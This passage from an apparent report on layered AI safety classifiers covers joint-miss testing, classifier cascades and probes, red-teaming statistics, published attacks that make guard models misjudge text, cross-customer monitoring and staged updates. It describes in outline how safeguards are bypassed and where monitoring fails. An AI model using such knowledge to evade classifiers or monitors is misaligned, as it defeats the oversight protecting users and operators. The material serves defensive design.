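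Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates were similarly unstable. Accounting for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation in their main experiment, 48% with the other automated attack and 34% with Llama-2. They had expected the safeguards to share weaknesses because they all protect the same chat model. They say that testing this would require changing the chat model in a controlled way while keeping the safeguards fixed.

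### Measuring joint misses on a customer's own traffic

A customer can measure how often its layers fail together without knowing why they do. The test requires a few hundred harmful requests that resemble those its own users send. It is narrower than systemic adversarial robustness, the measure described earlier, which counts the attacks needed to break a whole population of models.

Logs of blocked requests don't include joint misses, which are harmful requests that neither classifier blocked. Finding them by reading a sample of the traffic that passed is slow. If 10,000 requests include 5 joint misses, someone who reads 500 of the requests that passed will probably find none of them. The customer can also use harmful requests from users' complaints, past incidents and hired testers.

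People should label the requests without seeing either classifier's verdict. Using a language model instead is risky because it may make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because the judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers.

Both classifiers then have to judge every request. In normal operation, a request that one classifier blocks may never reach the other, so the logs would not show whether the other would have caught it. Suppose a customer sends 400 harmful requests to classifiers A and B and gets these results:

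| | B blocks | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 322 | 38 | 360 |
| A misses | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

A misses 10% and B misses 15%, so if they failed independently, we would expect 0.1 × 0.15 × 400 = 6 joint misses. The actual number is 22, or 5.5%. The ratio of actual to expected joint misses is about 3.7, where 1 would mean independence. This is a version of the "coincident-failure ratio" that Ghanem proposes for AI systems that check one another's work. On Yang's measure, the pair is equivalent to about 1.4 layers.

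For a customer that already has A, the most useful number is how many of A's misses B would stop. B stops 18 of the 40, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. The customer can weigh that gain against B's price and the delay it adds. Reading the 22 requests that both miss also helps the customer choose a second classifier, since many of them may involve one subject or language that a specialised filter could cover.

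Small tests give only rough estimates. With 22 joint misses in 400 requests, the true joint miss rate could reasonably be from about 3.5% to 8%. A test of 100 requests with no joint misses would not show that the layers are independent, because even if the true rate were 3%, about one such test in twenty would have none.

The customer should decide beforehand how to count requests that a classifier sends to a human. One of Yang's models sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. If no one at the company reviews such requests in time, they should count as misses.

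It should also record which version of the model produced each verdict. When Yang requested one Claude model, an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions, and in 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with the answer. A joint miss rate applies to the versions the customer tested, so the customer needs to measure it again when either one changes.

Harmless requests need the same treatment. Two classifiers that each block 2% of them will together block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The customer should also run both kinds of request through the complete product, including the main model, and then repeat the harmful ones with the classifiers switched off. Comparing the two runs shows how many harmful answers the classifiers prevent and how many harmful requests the main model refuses on its own.

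Ordinary traffic mostly shows how the layers perform against people who are not trying to defeat them. To estimate the joint miss rate under attack, the customer can hire testers, tell them about both classifiers and ask them to get requests past the whole stack. The customer should keep this rate separate from the one for ordinary traffic, because averaging the two would hide how the stack performs against a determined attacker.

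## Which designs limit the damage from one failure?

An extra layer helps only where it catches requests that the other layers miss. Customers and operators can also use designs that make a shared classifier harder to bypass. Other designs limit how many deployments are affected when the classifier fails, or how much an attacker gains from the failure.

### A stronger central classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened the classifiers that keep Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older system used one classifier for the request and another for the response. Attackers got past it with requests and responses that each looked harmless on their own.

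The replacement is an exchange classifier. It reads the request, then evaluates the request and response together as the main model writes the response. This used 50% more compute than the older system because a larger model now read the responses.

A cascade reduced the compute required. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units on average. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because its flags lead to another check, not a refusal.

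The final version replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe. A language model produces internal numbers called activations as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

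The probe and the classifier also made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did. Their scores on attack attempts were less correlated, although all of them had learned from the same kind of examples. A probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did, and used less compute.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A bypass counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

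| System | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost is clearly much lower, but the gain in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The two systems also guarded different Claude models.

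No one found a universal bypass of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The paid testers also found none for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside that programme later found at least one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% Anthropic published for its first system, though slightly above the rates of the two intermediate versions.

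A cascade also differs from two independent layers because an exchange that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier. An attacker therefore needs to evade only the probe. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the probe flag far more traffic than the system finally refuses.

Every platform that sells the model depends on the same system, so a bypass would work on all of them, however good the system becomes. The rate of high-risk bypasses fell by a factor of about 3.7, while the shared classifier in the 100-deployment example had to be 17 times as reliable as the separate ones. These figures measure different things, and a small company's own filter would probably be much weaker than Anthropic's older system. Still, better engineering alone may not offset the risk of relying on one shared system.

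Strong classifiers also require staff that few companies have. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the model's release by moving people from other teams.

A probe works only for the model whose activations it reads, so a classifier operator that never runs its customers' main models cannot offer one. A company that runs an open-weight model could train its own probe and combine it with a hosted classifier. An attacker with a bypass for the hosted classifier would then face a different probe at each such company.

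### A second classifier from another operator

A customer can depend less on one classifier by adding another. Ideally, the two would have nothing in common, but each difference between them protects against a different kind of failure.

| What differs | Failures it limits |
|---|---|
| Base model | A backdoor or blind spot that both classifiers would inherit |
| Training data and labels | Gaps in common examples, and poisoned examples |
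| Operator | Faulty updates, stolen publishing credentials, outages and closures |

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) shows how much classifiers can differ in which attacks beat them. Kanwat tried 52 kinds of attack on five open-weight classifiers, controlling only the text under review. The table shows how many kinds made a classifier miss more than half of the harmful items it had previously flagged.

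| Classifier | Kinds of attack that worked more than half the time |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 36 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 25 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 16 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8 |

At least 28 of the 52 kinds must have worked on both Llama Guard 3 and Shieldstral (44 + 36 − 52), even though different companies developed the two classifiers. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard may have had none in common. A customer choosing a second classifier to use with Llama Guard 3 would therefore learn more from a test like this than from the developers' names.

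None of the five classifiers was safe alone, since at least one kind of attack against each succeeded on more than 93% of the flagged items. Qwen3Guard's resistance also came with many false positives, as it flagged 27.8% of the harmless test items, compared with 2.8% for ShieldGemma. However, Kanwat had included some of the harmless items because classifiers tend to flag them.

A second check need not add much delay if it runs at the same time as the first. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneShield*, describe an IBM system that runs many small detectors in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest. If a hosted classifier takes 100 milliseconds and a local one takes 300, the customer waits 300 milliseconds instead of 400. Kumar and colleagues report that language models acting as judges are typically 5 to 10 times slower than ordinary classifiers, so if one check were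 a judge, its speed would determine the wait.

OneShield's detectors check for different things, such as personal details, self-harm or copied text, so they don't provide two independent judgments on the same risk. A component called the policy manager handles their findings according to each customer's rules. Customers can therefore set different policies, but the detectors and their updates all come from IBM.

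The customer also has to decide what happens when two classifiers disagree:

- If either one can block a request, a bypass has to beat both, but a faulty update to either can block harmless requests.
- If both have to agree before blocking, one faulty update does less damage, but a bypass has to beat only one.
- With three classifiers and a majority vote, a single failure in either direction changes nothing, but the customer pays for three.

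Most customers with two classifiers will probably let either one block. They then need a way to switch off a classifier that suddenly blocks too much. They also send their users' text to another company, unless they run the second classifier themselves.

### Giving deployments different classifiers

An operator could instead keep several classifiers and use only one for each request. Suppose it has three, and an attacker finds a bypass that beats only one of them.

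| Arrangement | Where the bypass works | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| All three check every request | Nowhere | 3 |
| The operator picks one at random for each request | At all 100 deployments, on one try in three | 1 |
| Each deployment always uses the same one | At about 33 deployments, on every try | 1 |

Picking at random stops two-thirds of the attacker's requests, but an attacker who needs only one answer can try again. The chance of getting through at least once is 1 − (2/3)² = 56% after two tries, 70% after three and 98% after ten. Random choice is a weak defence unless the operator also limits attempts.

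If the operator suspends an account at its first blocked request, the attacker gets one try, with a 33% chance of success. That rule would be too harsh for ordinary users, who sometimes trigger false positives, and an attacker could open more accounts. With five accounts, the chance rises to 87%. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, for example through a payment card or a school login, and it works better if the operator can recognise the same attack from several accounts.

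Fixed assignment suits harms that grow with the number of deployments, because repeating an attack doesn't get it past the classifiers on the other 67. It is less useful against an attacker who needs only one answer and can look for a deployment whose classifier they can bypass. Both arrangements also give some users a worse filter. If the three classifiers miss 5%, 10% and 30% of harmful requests, random choice misses 15% on average. The operator would do better to use the best classifier for everyone unless it expects targeted attacks.

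Changing only the wording of a policy adds little variety. Kanwat tried eight phrasings of the question a customer asks Shieldstral, with attacks adapted to each. The attacks had a median success rate of 99%. An attacker who did not know the customer's wording also succeeded every time. Customers with different wordings would still share the same classifier, which is where the weakness was.

### Monitoring across customers

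The operator can record which account sent each blocked request, then look for accounts with many blocks or for similar requests from several customers. This can help it connect an attacker's practice attempts at the school with the later attack on the bank. It can then slow the attacker down, suspend the accounts or warn the bank.

Counting each user's blocked requests can separate attackers from ordinary users if false positives are rare. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests would be blocked 0.5 times on average and would almost never reach ten blocks by chance. But false positives cluster among people in particular jobs. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so a biologist could have reached ten blocks in a morning.

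To trace the attempt that finally worked, the operator needs to keep the text of requests that passed long enough to compare them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company has a 30-day rule on Fable 5 traffic because it needs to compare exchanges across sessions and accounts.

The rule mainly affected businesses that had chosen zero data retention, under which the operator deletes prompts and responses after processing them. According to Anthropic, nothing changed for consumer accounts, because the company already kept their conversations.

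Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on these terms because they must limit who sees certain information.

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing or coordination between accounts. The content stays on the customer's own machines, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's key can decrypt. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of a suspected violation, but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's data log requirement.

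Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than two weeks later, on 1 September. Business customers had raised concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

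Both designs reduce the loss of privacy, but it is unclear how well they would catch the attack on the school and the bank. Neither announcement explains whether the automated systems compare one customer's logs with another's, and neither gives a detection rate. If each customer receives only the warnings about its own traffic, the school may learn that someone is probing the classifier while the bank gets no warning. OpenAI at least plans to receive a signal from every customer, and it could compare those signals.

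Anthropic also removed some monitoring before the replacement was ready. It planned to phase in the new system from the autumn, and in the meantime let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Under its general zero-retention terms, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could use those results to detect the 1,000 blocked attempts at the school, but without the text it could not identify the one that worked at the bank.

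These arrangements have exceptions. OpenAI may, with notice, withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. OpenAI always keeps images for human review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires companies to report such material.

### Staged updates and rollback

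An operator can keep a bad update from reaching every customer at once by testing the new version on examples not used in training, then running it on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone. If something goes wrong, the operator rolls back to the old version.

The operator can first run the new version in shadow, where it classifies real requests but its decisions have no effect. Anthropic did this with the system that uses a probe, on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from that run. A shadow run shows which harmless requests the new version would start blocking. If someone reads the requests that only the old version blocked, they can also find harmful ones that the new version would let through. A shadow run will not reveal harmful requests that both versions miss, or a backdoor that no one has yet used.

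The size of the first group to receive an update determines how soon a fault becomes visible. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 0.05% of traffic and a faulty update doubles that. A first group that sends 20,000 requests an hour would see about 20 blocks in that hour instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 blocks would miss the fault about one time in six, and a sound update would trigger it about one time in twenty. After a day, the group would have about 480 blocks instead of 240, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

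The operator should draw the first group from many customers, since a fault may affect only one kind of question.

During the first stage of a release, though, most customers remain open to the bypass that the new version repairs. A first stage of an hour adds less than 1% to the length of a 5-day repair, but a full day adds 20%. Rolling back the new version also exposes customers, because it reopens a weakness that may be widely known by then, so the operator may again need a narrow temporary rule against the reported attack.

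Another approach is to block too much at first and narrow the classifier later. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released the model with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and ambiguous requests. By Anthropic's own measurements, the 7 August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

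This order protects against missed harm while the work goes on, but harmless users get worse service in the meantime, as people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results did for about two months. A drop in false positives can also come from a more lenient policy rather than a better classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but attributes this partly to a decision to let users look for software vulnerabilities, which earlier safeguards had blocked.

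### What a repair can break

Retraining a classifier against some kinds of attack can also make it more resistant to others. Kanwat found a weakness in the classifier Shieldstral that let an attacker make it judge the wrong part of a text. The attack got 75% of flagged requests through. Kanwat then retrained Shieldstral on 16,250 examples to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. The success rate fell to between 0.8% and 1.6% on kinds of attack left out of the training.

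On Shieldstral, the side effects were small. Its false positive rate on harmless text that resembled the attack rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, and its general accuracy fell slightly, though the estimate is too uncertain to show that the drop is harmless. The same training raised that false positive rate much more on two other classifiers, from 2.4% to 22.5% on Llama Guard 3 and from 10.5% to 25.9% on Qwen3Guard. Kanwat does not know why. An operator who tried the method on one model and then applied it to another could therefore get many more false positives than expected.

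A slightly different way of retraining Shieldstral lowered the attack's success rate to 2.1%, which looks almost as good, but made the classifier miss harmful text in another part of the same input. It flagged only 0.8% of those cases, while the original classifier had flagged all of them. An operator who tested only the reported attack would have released the retrained classifier without finding this new weakness.

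The better repair also failed to stop an attacker who adapted to it. With access to the retrained classifier's scores and up to 300 attempts per request, an automated search succeeded on 47 of 50 requests. A search that did not use the original weakness also succeeded on 26 of those 47. A broader search that did not follow the scores succeeded on only 4 of 50. The broader search also used different material, so the scores may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports giving customers verdicts without scores and limiting attempts.

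Kanwat worked alone with small open-weight classifiers, and the original Shieldstral missed about half of the harmful test items before any attack. A large operator may do better, but its tests still need to include earlier bypasses, harmless text that resembles them, and harmful content in unusual places. It also needs to have someone attack the repaired version before release.

### Limits that don't depend on a classifier

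Some protections work even when every classifier is wrong. The simplest is to give the AI product fewer permissions. If the school's homework assistant cannot send email or open other pupils' records, no prompt can make it do so. *AgentGuardian* (2026) distinguishes such rules, which people write based on facts like who is asking and for what, from the judgements of models like Llama Guard. A written rule produces the same result however an attacker phrases the request.

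Permissions limit actions, so they matter most for AI agents. They do little to stop a model from giving a dangerous answer in text. They also fail if someone grants too many at the start, which is tempting because an agent with broad permissions takes less work to set up.

A person can confirm each action of a kind that an agent sometimes has to take, but this works only if the person has time to look. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking all of them would take 100 minutes, and many people would soon approve them without reading. If 5 of the actions are payments and only those need confirmation, the checks take two and a half minutes. The person should see the action itself, such as the amount and the recipient, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control its explanation.

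Tiered access, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, limits what someone can gain from a bypass. Since August, Fable 5 has passed flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic has also opened a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. A company that buys AI can apply the same idea by choosing a model no more capable than its product needs.

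Access tiers burden legitimate users, who have to prove their identity and may wait for approval. They also depend on accounts being used only by the people approved to use them. Anthropic reports that some misuse attempts involved stolen business credentials, which would give a thief the victim's level of access.

### Matching designs to failures

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves | How well tested |
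|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger shared classifier | The chance of a bypass | A bypass still reaches everyone, as does an outage | Extensive red-teaming, reported by the developer |
| Second classifier from another operator | Bypasses, outages, poisoning that lets harm through | Requests that both miss; over-blocking | Laboratory tests of joint misses and attacks |
| Different classifiers for different deployments | How many deployments one bypass opens | An attacker who needs one answer | Transfer experiments and arithmetic |
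| Monitoring across customers | Repeated probing | Attackers who practise on a private copy | Company announcements without detection rates |
| Staged updates | Faults that show up in ordinary traffic | Backdoors; known bypasses stay open longer | One published shadow run, and failures in other industries |
| Permissions, confirmation and tiers | What an attacker can do after a bypass | Harmful text within the user's tier | Mostly reasoning from how they work |

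A large operator can work on all of these. A small customer can't influence the central classifier or its updates, but it can choose the second classifier, the permissions and the model behind the product.

### A layout for a small customer

Suppose the school has one part-time technician and cannot train a classifier. It could arrange its homework assistant as follows:

1. Only pupils with a school login can use it. It has no tools and no access to school records, and it runs on a modest model that often refuses harmful requests by itself.
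2. The server sends each request to a hosted classifier and, at the same time, to an open-weight classifier on the school's own machine, with a different developer and base model. It later sends the answer to both, together with the request if they accept it.
3. Either classifier can block. If the hosted one stops answering, the local one continues alone.
4. Five blocks in a day pause the account until a teacher has looked at them. The school deletes the text of blocked requests after a week.
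5. The technician installs a new version of the local classifier only after testing it, and gets an alert if the hosted one starts blocking a fixed set of harmless questions.

The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests reach the main model. It uses the invented miss rates from the earlier test of two classifiers: 10% for the hosted one, 15% for the local one and 5.5% for both together.

| Situation | Hosted classifier alone | With the local classifier |
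|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10 | 5 or 6 |
| A bypass that always beats the hosted classifier but does not affect the local one | 100 | 15 |
| An outage, if the school fails open | 100 | 15 |
| A bypass that always beats both | 100 | 100 |

The second classifier helps most when the hosted one fails completely. If the main model refuses half of what reaches it, all these numbers halve. The pause after five blocks also makes it harder to practice attacks on the school before using them on the bank.

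Using two classifiers produces more false positives. If together they block 2% to 4% of harmless requests, as in the earlier example, they would block 100 to 200 out of 5,000 homework questions. That many blocks in a day would pause the accounts of some innocent pupils, so the school may have to raise the limit or loosen the local classifier's settings. If a faulty update makes the hosted classifier block nearly everything, the technician can switch it off and rely on the local one until the operator repairs the hosted one.

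If the school cannot afford the extra machine, it can still restrict logins, choose a less capable model and withhold tools from it. These steps cost little and keep working when the hosted classifier fails.
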